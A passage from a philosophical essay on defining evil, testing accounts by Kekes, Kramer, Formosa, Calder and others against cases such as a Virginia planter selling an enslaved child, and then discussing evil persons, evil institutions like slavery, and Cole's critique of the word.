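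| Arizona: "especially heinous, cruel, or depraved" | The victim's pain or anguish, or the killer's relish | Acceptable |
| Idaho: "utter disregard for human life" | Killing without feeling or sympathy | Acceptable |

The courts had to explain what their words of revulsion meant by referring to the victim's suffering, the killer's pleasure and his lack of feeling. Philosophers who define evil by harm, pleasure or a lack of restraint had identified much the same features.

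The narrower meanings have the same problems as the philosophers' definitions. A man who shoots a sleeping family one by one has tortured nobody, so "torture or serious physical abuse" would be too narrow as a definition of evil. Idaho's phrase is hard to apply. The trial judge had found that Creech's attack showed "an excessive violent rage", and a lower federal court couldn't see how such a killer was cold-blooded. The Supreme Court called it a close question whether the phrase singled out few enough murderers, but decided that it did, because some killers act from anger, jealousy or revenge. It did not decide whether the phrase fit Creech.

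These cases don't show that "vile" and "heinous" are meaningless. Singer points out that when a writer describes the soldiers at Nanking as showing "incredible bestiality", the phrase expresses horror and is also true. Godfrey's crime was horrible too, but so is nearly every other murder, so a jury can't use the word to identify the worst ones. The law also needs more precision than ordinary moral talk. People can reasonably call a crime evil without having a rule that would justify executing someone.

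### What people call evil

Singer distrusts surveys of how people use the word "evil", yet his own test rests on a claim about what most people can conceive of doing, which surveys could check. Surveys could also show which judgements about evil are widely shared. This matters if we agree with Formosa that a definition may overrule weak intuitions but not hard ones.

The psychologists Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman (2016), in *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, studied how people judge someone who feels pleasure or indifference at a serious harm to another person. Participants judged those who enjoyed the harm to be both immoral and evil, even when they had only observed it. Someone who caused the harm and was merely indifferent to it could also seem evil.

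The first result suggests that ordinary people would condemn the hidden voyeur, about whom philosophers disagree. But the participants were judging people, not acts, so Calder can accept the result and still say that the voyeur does no evil by watching. The result about indifference counts against Steiner's definition if he means to capture ordinary usage, because he thinks that nobody does evil without taking pleasure in it.

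*The Cognition of Severe Moral Failure* (2018) uses Gromet and colleagues as part of the evidence for a more general theory, that people are led to see an act as evil by the aggressor's apparent attitude to the victim's weakness and need, not by the amount of damage. The paper also draws on the psychoanalyst Christopher Bollas, who wrote mainly about serial killers who win the trust of people in need. Bollas thinks the evil person horrifies us because he "lacks a logical emotional link" to his victim, so our horror is combined with incomprehension.

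The amount of damage probably matters at least somewhat. A teenager who trips up a toddler to make his friends laugh shows contempt for someone small and helpless, but few people would call this evil unless the child was badly hurt. The theory may still help explain why so many people accepted slavery and failed to recognise it as evil. Slaveholders liked to describe themselves as the protectors of dependants who could not look after themselves, and someone who believed this would see the planter's attitude to weakness as kind. But we can't use the theory to determine which of people's judgements were right.

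*The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* (2025) tests, across a wide range of offences, whether calling an act evil predicts anything that calling it wrong doesn't. The researchers used regression, which can estimate how strongly one rating predicts an outcome when another rating stays the same. Ratings of evil and ratings of wrongness each helped predict participants' general attitudes to punishing the offender. But only ratings of evil independently predicted support for the death penalty and doubts that the offender could be rehabilitated.

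This is some evidence that people mean more by "evil" than "very wrong", as Garrard and Haybron believe. But participants may have given nearly all the worst crimes the highest score for wrongness. Those scores then couldn't distinguish one terrible crime from another, and the ratings of evil might predict more only because they still varied. Some participants may also have wanted the offender dead first and called the act evil because of that, the kind of usage that made Singer distrust surveys.

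## Definitions that combine several conditions

Many philosophers think a definition of evil has to include both the victim's suffering and the wrongdoer's state of mind, the same two things American courts considered when they narrowed words like "heinous." In *A Conception of Evil*, Formosa argues for this by elimination. A definition based only on harm includes Dave, who drove home drunk and killed a family. A definition based only on the wrongdoer's state of mind includes a shoplifter who steals out of defiance. A definition based only on other people's horror leaves out both the victim and the wrongdoer. Formosa concludes that if any approach can work, it is a combination of these.

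This argument is a reason to combine conditions, but it doesn't settle which ones to choose or how to join them. Suppose we define evil as any culpable act that does grave harm. That includes Dave, so we add that the agent must hate his victims. This excludes Dave, but also the slaveholder, who hates nobody. Requiring hatred *or* indifference would bring the slaveholder back, perhaps along with some people who were merely thoughtless. Each repair risks a new mistake, because an extra condition can only remove acts and an alternative joined with "or" can only add them.

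### The sold child

Kekes, Kramer and Formosa combine their conditions in different ways, and one hard case shows the differences. To pay a debt of five hundred dollars, a planter in 1840s Virginia sells an eight-year-old boy to a trader who will take him to Mississippi. The planter knows that the boy and his mother will probably never see each other again, and they never do. He bears them no ill will, and he is sorry when she begs him to stop. The sale is legal, and his neighbours would have done the same. He could have sold his carriage and horses instead, but he would have been ashamed to be seen without them.

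Almost everyone today would readily call this sale evil. It is a hard case because the planter's motive is ordinary and he has some sympathy for the people he harms.

### Kekes's fixed list

Kekes, in *The Roots of Evil* (2005), gives a fixed list. An act is evil only if it meets all three of these conditions, and any act that meets them all is evil:

- The agent has a malevolent motive, meaning that he treats his victims with ill will, rage or hatred.
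- The act causes harm that is both serious and excessive.
- The agent has no morally acceptable excuse.

Kekes illustrates the list with a robber. Robbing someone at gunpoint is morally bad, but it is evil to take the money and then torture, mutilate and murder the victim. The extra violence doesn't get the robber any more money, so Kekes takes it as a sign of malevolence. He also accepts that a malevolent act may do no harm, and so not be evil, if a bomb fails to explode or a gun misfires.

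On Kekes's account, the planter has no excuse. Kekes rejects appeals to prudence, and he holds people responsible if they follow "conventions they ought to have rejected", so the neighbours' approval doesn't matter.

The harm condition is more complicated. Kekes mostly discusses physical harms, such as the loss of a limb or of one's sight, because the seriousness of losing love or happiness is harder to judge. But he grants that serious harm need not be physical, and losing one's mother for good at eight surely qualifies. Kekes calls harm excessive when it is more than the agent needed to do to achieve his end. The planter had the carriage, so he could have paid the merchant without selling anybody, and the harm was excessive. If he had owned nothing else of value, the harm would not have been excessive. A poor planter would therefore escape a charge that a rich one faces for the same sale.

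The planter feels no ill will, rage or hatred, so the sale doesn't meet the motive condition. A definition with a fixed list requires every condition, so under it the sale isn't evil. It would have been evil if he had sold the boy to punish the mother for answering back, although she and her son would have lost just as much.

Kekes might reply that actions can show malevolence. He says torturing children does, and perhaps selling them does too, whatever the seller feels. The definition would then cover the planter, but "malevolence" would no longer refer to ill will, rage or hatred. It would mean little more than doing grave harm without an excuse, which the other two conditions already cover.

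Kekes's own examples raise the same problem. His book studies six cases, including the medieval crusade against the Albigensian heretics, Robespierre's Terror and Franz Stangl's command of a death camp, and he traces them to faith, ideology, ambition, envy, honour and boredom. Formosa objects that someone who acts from faith, or arguably even from ambition or boredom, is not malevolent in any normal sense. Kekes could answer that faith led the crusaders to hate the heretics, which is probably true of many crusaders. But he also says callousness, stupidity and negligence can each explain some cases of evil, and a negligent person need not hate anyone.

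In a review of *The Roots of Evil*, Morton regrets that Kekes's discussion of the Holocaust focuses on Stangl, who played an active and horrible part in it. Morton suggests looking at slavery, in which many "ordinary well-meaning, personally kind people" were accomplices in evil. This is a good suggestion because a malevolence condition leaves such people out.

In 2005 the philosopher Arne Johan Vetlesen proposed a fixed list of conditions that doesn't include malevolence. He defined doing evil as intentionally inflicting pain and suffering on another person, against her will, and causing her serious and foreseeable harm. The planter meets this definition if people intend everything they know they will cause, but not if they intend only what they aim at, because the mother's grief was of no use to him and so was not his aim.

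### Kramer's list with alternatives

In *law and ethics*, an interview with Marshall, Kramer says that evil conduct must come from one of three states of mind: sadistic malice, heartlessness or extreme recklessness. It must also be connected to severe harm and occur "in the absence of any significant extenuating circumstances".

The sale is clearly connected to severe harm. It keeps the boy enslaved and takes him from his mother, and De Wijze reports in *Small-Scale Evil* that Kramer counts enslavement among the severe harms, alongside torture, murder and rape.

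The planter isn't a sadist. He isn't exactly reckless either, because a reckless person takes a chance that something terrible will happen, and the planter knows that it will. That leaves heartlessness. De Wijze quotes Kramer's description of the relevant attitude as "utter disdain for the humanity and elementary well-being of someone else". Kramer adds that the evildoer regards the other person as a plaything to mistreat for his own sinister purposes. "Plaything" and "sinister" don't fit a man who is embarrassed about a debt and feels sorry for the mother, but he still puts a carriage ahead of a boy's whole childhood. He is heartless if that means failing to treat someone's life as mattering, though not if it means lacking feeling. The first reading is better, because on the second a slaveholder wouldn't be heartless as long as he felt sorry for the people he sold.

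The debt is hardly a significant extenuating circumstance, given the carriage. The answer would be less obvious if the merchant were about to have the whole family seized and auctioned one by one, and the planter could prevent this only by selling the boy. He might then say that he sold one child so that the mother could keep the other four. A defender of the mother might answer that the planter could have helped them all escape to Pennsylvania. Kramer's one-sentence version leaves us to judge whether the planter's plea is a "significant" extenuating circumstance.

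### Can a list of states of mind be complete?

Formosa objected that Kramer's list leaves out motives such as anger and fear. In *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, he shows how long a list of motives might have to be. His examples include racism, envy, spite, boredom, greed, pride, vengefulness and misguided ideas of justice or honour, and he thinks there are many more. A definition with too short a list leaves out some perpetrators, but if we add a motive whenever a new atrocity occurs, the list records our verdicts without explaining them.

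Evil acts done from anger or fear are a strong objection to a list of motives, but they don't show that Kramer has left something out, because his list isn't quite a list of motives. Heartlessness is an attitude towards the victim, and many different motives can go with it. A man who kills his children to hurt his wife for leaving him acts from anger, and he is also heartless towards the children. A dictator who has a rival's whole family shot because he is afraid of revenge acts from fear, and he is heartless too.

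But if "heartless" covers every one of these people, it may come to mean only that someone was willing to do grave harm without a good enough reason. Kramer's list would then be complete because one of its items was so broad. "Heartless" would still exclude Dave, who would have been appalled if he had pictured the other car, and perhaps the jealous husband who kills in a rage. Whom the condition excludes depends mostly on what "heartless" means, and Kramer's short definition doesn't explain it.

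### Formosa's weighing

Formosa avoids the list by asking for an overall judgement. His 2013 theory says that an evil act is a wrong that meets three conditions:

1. The agent is morally responsible for what happens to the victim.
2. The victim suffers what would at least normally be a very significant harm.
3. Considering all the relevant factors, we judge that the agent "acts very badly".

Formosa names three factors for the last condition, which are how deliberate the act was (how much the agent foresaw, knew and planned), how reprehensible the motive was, and how severe and gratuitous the harm was. Harm is gratuitous if it is the agent's goal or goes beyond what the agent needed to achieve that goal. This is close to Kekes's idea of excess, but Formosa doesn't require it. None of the three factors is necessary or sufficient by itself, and each can make up for weakness in another.

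The planter meets the first condition, because he knows what he is doing and nobody forces him. He also meets the second, because the boy loses the person who raised him, the mother loses her child, and neither is likely to recover fully.

He also acts deliberately. He has had time to think, he has bargained with the trader, and he has listened to the mother. The harm is extremely grave, and the carriage makes it partly gratuitous. His motive is harder to assess, because Formosa suggests two ways to grade motives that give different results. On the first, which he takes from Aristotle, a motive is more reprehensible the less natural or necessary it is. Wanting to pay a debt is a very natural motive, so the planter's is mild by this standard. On the second, which he takes from Kant, what matters is what the motive implies about the worth of the people affected. A wish to settle a debt is harmless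 in itself, but a readiness to settle it with somebody's son implies that the boy is worth less than other people.

Most of us would conclude that he acts very badly, so Formosa's theory gives the right answer, but nothing in the theory forces that conclusion. Formosa says we have to decide case by case how much each factor counts, and that no further rule can help. He warns only against common errors, such as overestimating how bad other people's motives are and underestimating the influence of their situation.

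We can see the problem by adding numbers, which Formosa doesn't do. Suppose Ann and Ben both score the planter 8 out of 10 for deliberateness, 9 for harm and 3 for motive, and agree that an average above 6 means he acts very badly. Ann counts the factors equally and gets 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. Ben thinks motive matters as much as the other two factors together, so he counts it twice and gets 23 ÷ 4, or 5.75. Ann concludes that the sale was evil and Ben that it wasn't, though they agree about every fact and both apply the same theory correctly.

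The theory therefore gives up a good deal of precision. Formosa is aware of the danger, and he rejected a simpler definition because it didn't explain what "acting very badly" is. His final version keeps that phrase and adds the factors to consider, without settling what we should conclude from them.

Formosa can reply that serious moral judgements often work like this. A judge who sentences a burglar considers the planning, the damage and the burglar's history without a formula. In American capital trials, a jury must first find a specific aggravating circumstance, and only then weighs everything else about the crime and the criminal. Formosa's theory has a similar structure, since it requires responsibility and grave harm before any weighing begins. But these conditions don't exclude much. Dave meets both, and so do many careless drivers, so the theory has to rely mostly on the weighing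 to separate evil from other terrible wrongs.

### The 2008 and 2013 versions

Formosa changed his theory between 2008 and 2013, and some of the changes affect the planter.

| | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | At least partly responsible | Morally responsible |
| Harm, at least normally | Life-wrecking or life-ending | Very significant, such as death or a serious loss of autonomy |
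| Overall judgement | The agent deserves our very strongest condemnation | The agent acts very badly |
| Factors he names | Intention, motive, effect on the agent, degree of harm, situation, circumstances | Deliberateness, motive, and the degree, type and gratuitousness of the harm |

The 2008 wording of the overall judgement is nearly circular. Formosa begins by saying that "evil" expresses our strongest moral condemnation, so it isn't very informative to add that evil acts are the ones whose agents deserve it. The 2013 wording avoids this, but it seems to set the standard too low. Dave acted very badly in the ordinary sense, yet Formosa doesn't think his act was evil. The 2013 wording excludes Dave's act only if "very badly" means something like "badly enough to deserve our strongest condemnation", which makes it nearly circular again.

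The other important change is to the factors, which in 2008 also included how the act affected the agent, his situation and his upbringing. Formosa's example is a paedophile who abuses children although he knows it is wrong. The man is sick with remorse soon afterwards, repeatedly seeks treatment, tries to avoid children and was himself abused as a child. Formosa thinks these details make it less clear that the man's acts are evil, though the harm to the children may still outweigh them. The 2013 list doesn't mention remorse, upbringing or situation. The list is open, so we could add them back, but a reader who used only the named factors would judge the man more harshly.

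The 2008 version is also more lenient towards the planter, because he grew up among people who sold children, and Formosa then thought that a situation that encourages evil counts somewhat in the agent's favour. But Formosa called situation and circumstances the least important factors, so they probably wouldn't stop the planter's act from counting as evil. Leaving them out seems an improvement in a theory of evil *acts*. A man's remorse the next morning or his miserable childhood may affect how we should treat him, but it is odd to think that either changes what he did to the child.

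### Calder's extra condition

Calder's definition is a fixed list, but it does much better with the planter than Kekes's does. The planter wants the trader to take the boy away in exchange for money. He can't make this sale without the harm, and five hundred dollars doesn't justify that harm, so his goal is unworthy in Calder's sense, whatever he feels.

The planter also meets the closeness condition that Calder added in 2022, because he has known the boy from birth and arranges the sale himself. The condition is more useful in judging the merchant. Suppose he lives in London and presses for payment, knowing that planters in debt often sell children. He has never met the family, and he lets the planter decide how to raise the money. Calder can say that the merchant is complicit in evil but that only the planter does it, which seems a fair way to divide the blame.

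According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Zachary Goldberg argued in 2019 that we can't fully understand evil without understanding the unequal power between perpetrators and victims. The mother can only beg, and the planter can ignore her. But ordinary parenting and employment also involve unequal power, so including it in a definition of evil doesn't help much unless we add how people use it.

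### Giving up on a definition

After so many repairs, someone might suspect that evil acts share no single feature. The psychiatrist Robert Simon, whom Singer quotes, compares evil to a thick rope and thinks that trying to define it is a fool's errand. Singer disagrees. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used a similar image in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes a thread that is strong because many fibres overlap, although no fibre runs through its whole length. Chess, football and patience, for example, have no single feature that makes them all games, but they resemble one another in different ways, as members of a family do.

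In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. She suggested that we sort things by how closely they resemble a prototype, or best example. If evil works this way, its prototype might be torture for pleasure, and other acts would be evil if they were similar enough.

A concept can have typical examples and still have a definition, however. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although both numbers fit the exact definition of "odd" equally well. Likewise, sadistic torture may come to mind before the planter's sale because of how we picture evil, not because of what evil is. How typical the sale is also depends on the choice of prototype. It differs from sadistic torture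 in motive, but if the prototype is slavery, the sale is highly typical.

A family resemblance account can be more definite than this. Suppose an act is evil if it has any three of these four features:

| Agent | Does grave harm | Knows what he is doing | Has a bad motive | Has no justification or excuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic torturer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Planter who sells the child | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
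| Failed bomber | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Pleased liar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Negligent driver | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

The rule makes no single feature necessary, and it gives good answers about the torturer, the planter and the driver. But it doesn't distinguish a man who plants a bomb from one who tells a harmless lie for fun.

Psychiatrists handle a similar difficulty in diagnosing major depression by requiring at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. We could likewise require grave harm, counting harm that the agent intends or culpably risks, which would include the bomber and exclude the liar. But this rule would still count a surgeon who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg and enjoys the screams. To exclude the operation, we have to require a lack of justification too. An evil act then needs grave harm,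 no justification or excuse, and at least one of the two remaining features, knowledge or a bad motive. This is no longer a family resemblance, but a set of necessary and sufficient conditions with alternatives, like Kramer's. It still isn't a good definition, because it includes the father who pushed two strangers off a raft to save his daughter.

McGinn rejects family resemblance for a different reason. He thinks that defining evil only by resemblance, or by "brute disjunction" (a bare list joined by "or"), would amount to "no definition at all", though he admits that the variety of evils, from genocide to slander, might tempt us to do so. He wants "evil" to name one coherent kind of human badness, so that we can justify having the word and know what to look for.

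The first complaint is too strong, since the three-out-of-four rule is definite, though wrong. The demand for a coherent kind is more reasonable, because a list should have some reason for including its items. But relying on a single feature creates a serious problem for McGinn. He requires the evildoer to destroy something good as an end in itself, so his definition leaves out the planter, who would have been just as happy to pay his debt without selling the boy.

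## Evil persons, evil institutions and the misuse of the word

A planter who sells a child to keep his carriage does evil, but he is not necessarily an evil man. He may be loyal to his friends and never sell anyone again. People also use the word for things other than acts, such as slavery, the SS and whole countries. So someone with a good definition of evil acts can still misuse the word by applying it to everyone connected with those acts.

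### Acts first, or persons first

Russell defines evil persons as people strongly disposed to do evil acts. On his reading, Haybron instead explains an evil act as the kind of thing an evil person would characteristically do. Russell objects that evil people also walk to the shops and eat dinner, and that people who aren't evil sometimes do horrendous things.

This argument is a little hasty. Eating dinner isn't especially characteristic of evil people, and an honest man can tell a lie characteristic of swindlers. A decent person might, on one terrible day, do what evil people characteristically do. Haybron needs to allow for this, since he says, as quoted by Singer, that "most evil actions are not the product of evil people".

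If we define evil acts by reference to evil persons, we have to describe the evil person without mentioning evil acts. Haybron's evil person is consistently vicious. He hardly ever feels for others, and nothing moves him to do right. Such a person will also jump queues and forget his mother's birthday out of indifference, and these acts are as characteristic of him as anything else he does. To avoid counting them as evil, we would have to add that an evil act must do or risk grave harm. That requirement is already most of a definition of evil acts, and the description of the evil person adds very little to it.

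Singer says that "evil" applies primarily to persons and organisations, but he defines an evil person in terms of evil acts, as one who knowingly does, wills or orders them, or stays indifferent to them when he could stop them. We therefore have to know which acts are evil before we can identify an evil person. Singer also seems unsure whether a single act can show that someone is evil. He says that someone who did evil is not necessarily an evil person, because we have to judge a whole life, but also that anyone who would do what Lawrence Singleton did to Mary Vincent is evil. Perhaps he thinks that some acts are so bad that one is enough.

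### Four accounts of the evil person

Kekes calls people evil when they are "regular sources of evil". McGinn thinks an evil character is one that takes pleasure in other people's pain and is pained by their pleasure. Calder counts people as evil if they are regularly prone to desire someone's grave harm for an unworthy goal. Russell requires a strong disposition to do evil when nobody is deceiving or pressuring the person, and he adds that we can't expect an evil person to reform.

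Three cases show how these accounts differ. The one-time killer broods for years over a plan to shoot as many strangers as he can, then does it in a single afternoon. The harmless sadist enjoys other people's suffering but will never cause any. The repentant perpetrator tortured prisoners for five years in a secret police force, then came to see what he had done and turned himself in.

| Account | One-time killer | Harmless sadist | Repentant perpetrator |
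|---|---|---|---|
| Kekes: regularly does evil | Not evil | Not evil | Evil for those five years, not now |
| McGinn: enjoys others' pain | Evil only if he enjoys it | Evil | Evil then only if he enjoyed it, not now |
| Calder: regularly desires grave harm for an unworthy goal | Evil, even before he shoots | Evil if he desires the suffering as well as enjoying it | Evil then, not now |
| Russell: strong disposition to do evil, no prospect of reform | Evil if we couldn't have expected him to reform | Evil only if feelings count as well as acts | Not evil now, and perhaps never |

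The killer is a good counterexample by Russell to Kekes, because it would be odd to say that a man who spent years planning a massacre wasn't evil since he carried out only one. *Being Evil by Luke Russell* (2022), a review of his later book, goes further and describes a school shooter as already evil during the years he spent building up hatred in his basement. That may be right about him, but we say it knowing that he went on to kill. Many lonely people have hateful fantasies and never hurt anyone, and nobody could have told from those years alone whether he was one of them.

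A definition that requires regular evil desires, instead of regular evil acts, still leaves out some evil people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an evil person stranded on a desert island. After some years he thinks only about food and shelter, and his cruel desires have faded for lack of anyone to be cruel to. If they would return as soon as a boat landed, he seems to be as evil as ever. This is why most philosophers prefer to define an evil person by dispositions, which can exist without being triggered, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

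Dispositions can also explain why someone who can't act might be evil. Stanley Benn described a man, completely paralysed and unable to speak, who spends his life hating everyone around him and rejoicing in their misfortunes. He does no wrong, so he looks like a counterexample to any account based on acts. Barry, in *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, compares him to a crystal vase in bubble wrap, which is still fragile even though it won't break when dropped. Similarly, the man's paralysis stops him from acting on his disposition to do evil but doesn't remove it.

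Barry gives the same reply to the case of the harmless sadist. If the sadist is tied down, he is like the wrapped vase, still disposed to do harm but prevented from doing it. To be a real counterexample, he must be free to act and still never press a button within easy reach that would prolong the torture he is enjoying. Barry finds such a person hard to conceive. I don't think it is so hard, because people often refuse to do things they would enjoy. One example is the second version of Bert, who tortures a robot but whose conscience forbids him to touch a real person.

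Bert's case also shows what is wrong with McGinn's account. Someone may feel pleasure at another person's pain, be horrified by the feeling and wish he could get rid of it. He deserves pity, and calling him evil would be like blaming him for a reflex. An evil person also doesn't need such feelings. A man who regularly runs down pedestrians because he can't be bothered to brake is evil, even though he feels nothing about them.

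Calder's account excludes the horrified man, since he doesn't desire the harm. It includes the indifferent driver, at least if his wish to keep driving counts as a desire for something he knows involves their deaths. But it has the same low threshold as Calder's definition of evil acts, so an office schemer who is always trying to get rivals sacked might qualify as an evil person even if he never succeeds.

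Haybron sets a much higher standard by requiring that an evil person have no good side. His 2002 chapter, *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, contrasts this with the more usual view that evil people have some vice to an extreme degree. Calder replies with the example of Bob, who regularly tortures children for fun but also volunteers at a home for the elderly out of real compassion. Bob's compassion for the elderly does not stop us from calling him evil. Singer makes a similar point about a crime boss who has his enemies slowly cut to death but is kind to his mother.

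### Obedient volunteers and "write-offs"

Russell includes conditions about pressure and reform so that few people count as evil. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning, and had them give a man in the next room stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and in the best-known version 26 of 40 went up to the highest switch. If it is evil to give a stranger a shock that might kill him, most of us seem to have a disposition to do evil, and on a simple dispositional account most of us are evil people.

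Russell answers that Milgram deceived and pressured his volunteers, so what they did doesn't show what they would do if they were free to choose. Calder doubts that Russell needs the condition that people be free. The volunteers were surprised and distressed, and many might have refused to come back for a second session, in which case they had no strong disposition to act as they did. Calder also asks when the condition applies, since surprising features of our circumstances influence us all the time and a dictatorship puts pressure on everyone who lives in it.

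Calder prefers to say that most of us could *become* evil people in a bad enough environment, which seems right. If a man learns to kill without hesitation in his first year as a camp guard, and then kills willingly for three more years, he has become an evil person, even if he would have lived decently in peacetime.

The condition about reform is harder to defend. Russell says evil people are, for practical purposes, moral "write-offs" whom we can't change by ordinary means such as moral argument. Calder compares Darlene, whose disposition to do evil is firmly fixed, with Geoff, who has the same disposition but is capricious and might drift out of it. If both are torturing people this year, it is hard to see why only Darlene is evil. And if the repentant torturer's reform shows that he was never a write-off, then he wasn't an evil person even while he worked for the secret police, and nobody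 could have known this until years later.

Cole, in *Deliver us from Evil* (2019), thinks that irredeemable people exist only in fiction. Matthew Kramer illustrates his theory of the death penalty with two invented monsters, and Cole points out that an author can give invented people any state of mind. Real offenders tend to have histories. Many of the soldiers who committed atrocities in the Congo, for instance, were child soldiers with severe traumas, and Cole cites the World Health Organization's view that rehabilitating such children is slow and expensive but possible. This shows that it is risky to decide who can't change, especially if the decision affects whether we try to rehabilitate them, though it doesn't show that everybody can. *Irredeemable Evildoers as Post-Persons* (2026) still defends the idea that some people are irredeemable, arguing that on some accounts of personhood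 certain evildoers have stopped being persons, a status that philosophers usually discuss in connection with injury and illness.

Barry keeps evil people rare in a different way, by narrowing the definition of evil *acts*. He argues that an act done with compunction is morally better than the same act done without it, and that evil acts are the worst acts, so nobody can do evil while feeling compunction. He then lists what perpetrators of genocide have suffered afterwards, including nightmares, depression, impotence and heavy drinking. The drinking was common in the police battalion that shot the Jews of Józefów. He concludes that very many perpetrators of genocide did not do evil.

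That is far too much to accept just to keep evil people rare. The evidence is also mostly about how the men felt later, while the argument depends on their having felt guilty as they fired. Some of them may have been drinking to forget the blood, not because they felt guilty. Even a man who wept as he shot a child did evil to that child. If our theory of evil people implies otherwise, we should change the theory.

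### What makes slavery evil as a practice

An "evil institution" can be an organisation, like the SS, or a social practice, like slavery. Slavery is harder for a definition to account for because its participants differed so much. Suppose a widow in Virginia in the 1820s inherits six enslaved people. She feeds them well, never whips them and would never sell them. If slavery was evil, it was presumably evil on her farm too, and a definition should explain why.

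Defining an evil institution by what its members do leaves out some cases it should include and lets in others it shouldn't. Slavery would be evil because so many owners were brutal, and the widow's farm would be an exception. If several nurses at a hospital secretly murdered their patients, the hospital would count as an evil institution, though nothing about how it worked had encouraged them.

Defining an evil institution by its purpose works for genocide, which aims to destroy a people, and it works well for organisations. Five men who meet in a shed to plan the poisoning of a city's water have formed an evil group, even if they never agree on a plan. But the purpose of slavery was to produce cotton and sugar and get the housework done, so this definition wrongly excludes it, just as a malice requirement wrongly excludes slaveholders who acted without malice.

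Card instead counts an institution as evil if its normal operation does foreseeable, intolerable harm without justification. Slavery needed auctions, patrols and whippings, so they were part of its normal operation rather than abuses of it. In 1829 North Carolina's highest court overturned the conviction of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia and shot her when she ran from a whipping. Judge Thomas Ruffin admitted that he found the principle harsh, but wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute".

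The widow has this power too and chooses not to use it. If she dies in debt, her creditors can have the six people sold to six different buyers without anyone breaking a rule. She can't easily prevent this by freeing them, since from 1806 Virginia required freed people to leave the state within a year. Her good will protects them only while she lives and stays solvent.

The widow's case also bears on Calder's stricter test, which counts an institution as evil only if intolerable harm is an essential part of it. If harm means suffering, her farm seems to show that slavery can exist without intolerable harm, so slavery would not count as evil. If harm includes living at the mercy of someone who may sell your children, every slave is harmed and slavery passes the test. Calder surely wants the second result, so he needs a broad view of harm, such as Formosa's idea of lost autonomy. Card's test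 correctly counts slavery as evil on either view.

However, Card's test depends heavily on the words "without justification". Road traffic kills more than a million people a year in normal operation, and we can foresee this quite accurately. Most of us think the benefits justify having roads, though perhaps not roads as dangerous as many countries allow. The same words caused the trouble over marriage, where Card had to compare the institution with its alternatives. The comparison is easy for slavery, because people can grow cotton for wages.

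Someone who takes part in an evil institution is not necessarily an evil person. The widow's own share is small, and her case fits what Card told Brooks about inexcusable rules. Formosa adds that it is always wrong to call all the members of a nation, race or culture evil, because they were born into it and can't freely leave. He thinks we may sometimes, with great care, say it of people who chose to join the Nazi party, a criminal gang or Al-Qaeda.

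Even choosing to join may not be enough to condemn a member, since some people join a ruling party to keep a teaching job. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal declared the SS a criminal organisation, but it required that members had known what the organisation was doing. It also left out men whom the state had drafted without giving them a choice and who had committed no crimes themselves. Knowledge and choice together seem a better standard than membership alone.

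### Monsters and enemies

Cole began his research convinced that human beings can will suffering for its own sake. He studied torturers, serial killers and the perpetrators of the Holocaust to prove it, but the idea made less sense to him as he learned more about them. In *The Myth of Evil* (2006), he concluded that evil belongs to mythology. He grants that philosophers have subtler theories, but thinks they have little influence on how the public uses the word. In popular culture and politics, he says, an evil person is a monster in human shape who wants to hurt us for no further reason. He argues that calling someone evil gives him a part in a story, like Satan's, so we needn't ask about his history or motives, and negotiating with him makes no sense.

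This view goes back to Friedrich Nietzsche. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he argued that the weak invented the concept of evil out of envy and resentment, as revenge on their rulers. He also thought the concept did lasting damage by teaching people to value relief from suffering above strength and achievement. Cole takes from him the question of why people want to use the word, but most of Cole's examples are of governments and newspapers using it against enemies and outcasts, rather than of the weak using it against the strong.

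George W. Bush's "axis of evil" is the standard recent example. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, such language probably made the mistreatment of suspected terrorists more likely and peace with Iraq, Iran and North Korea less likely. This is plausible but hard to prove, since relations with all three were already very bad. Formosa gives more direct evidence that the word can help killers. An SS pamphlet described Jews as creatures of "unparalleled evil" who only looked human, and party officials in Rwanda described Tutsis as devils with horns and tails when they ordered the killing.

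Card replies that if the risk of abuse were enough reason to drop a concept, we would have to drop "right" and "wrong" as well. As Russell points out, Himmler and Eichmann both appealed to duty, and this shows that they were wrong about their duty, not that nobody has any. A sceptic can answer that "evil" is more dangerous than those words because it is our harshest condemnation and people mean such different things by it. Someone who says that a prisoner did evil may mean only that he did something terrible, while his listeners conclude that the prisoner is beyond reform and should never be released.

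That answer has some force, but it is at least as good a reason to explain the word more carefully as to abandon it. Formosa also doubts that abandoning it would help. He thinks demonising comes partly from ordinary psychological tendencies, such as seeing members of other groups as all alike, and blaming their bad behaviour on character but our own on circumstances. Rwandan broadcasters could demonise Tutsis without the word "evil" by calling them cockroaches.

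Garrard and McNaughton object that if nothing is evil, the horror people feel at atrocities must be a kind of mistake. Cole replies that we can be horrified by what happened to the victims without any theory of evil agents, and he notes that the journalist Adam Hochschild wrote a harrowing report on the Congo without using the word "evil". Cole is right about horror, but Hochschild was asking why ordinary people had become killers and rapists, and a reporter can answer that without deciding what to call their acts. We can still call the rapes evil after we understand how they resulted from greed, fear and bad leaders.

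Garrard and McNaughton also think it is morally objectionable to question victims of atrocities who call what happened to them evil. They are right about acts, since a survivor of Auschwitz does not have to defend the word to anyone, but less clearly right about people. A survivor who concluded that all Germans were evil would be making an understandable mistake, and Formosa's rule about groups explains why it is a mistake.

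Cole's argument is strongest against the idea that an evil person is someone to write off. Russell himself accepts that, if demonising means writing people off, then in calling an enemy an evil person "we are demonizing the enemy". Cole is less persuasive about evil acts. Card's definition can apply to things that respectable people do every day, and it doesn't imply that the people who do them are monsters. It may even make us less tempted to see evildoers as monsters, because it lets us say that ordinary men shot the people of Józefów and that what they did was evil.

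### The cost of using the word too little

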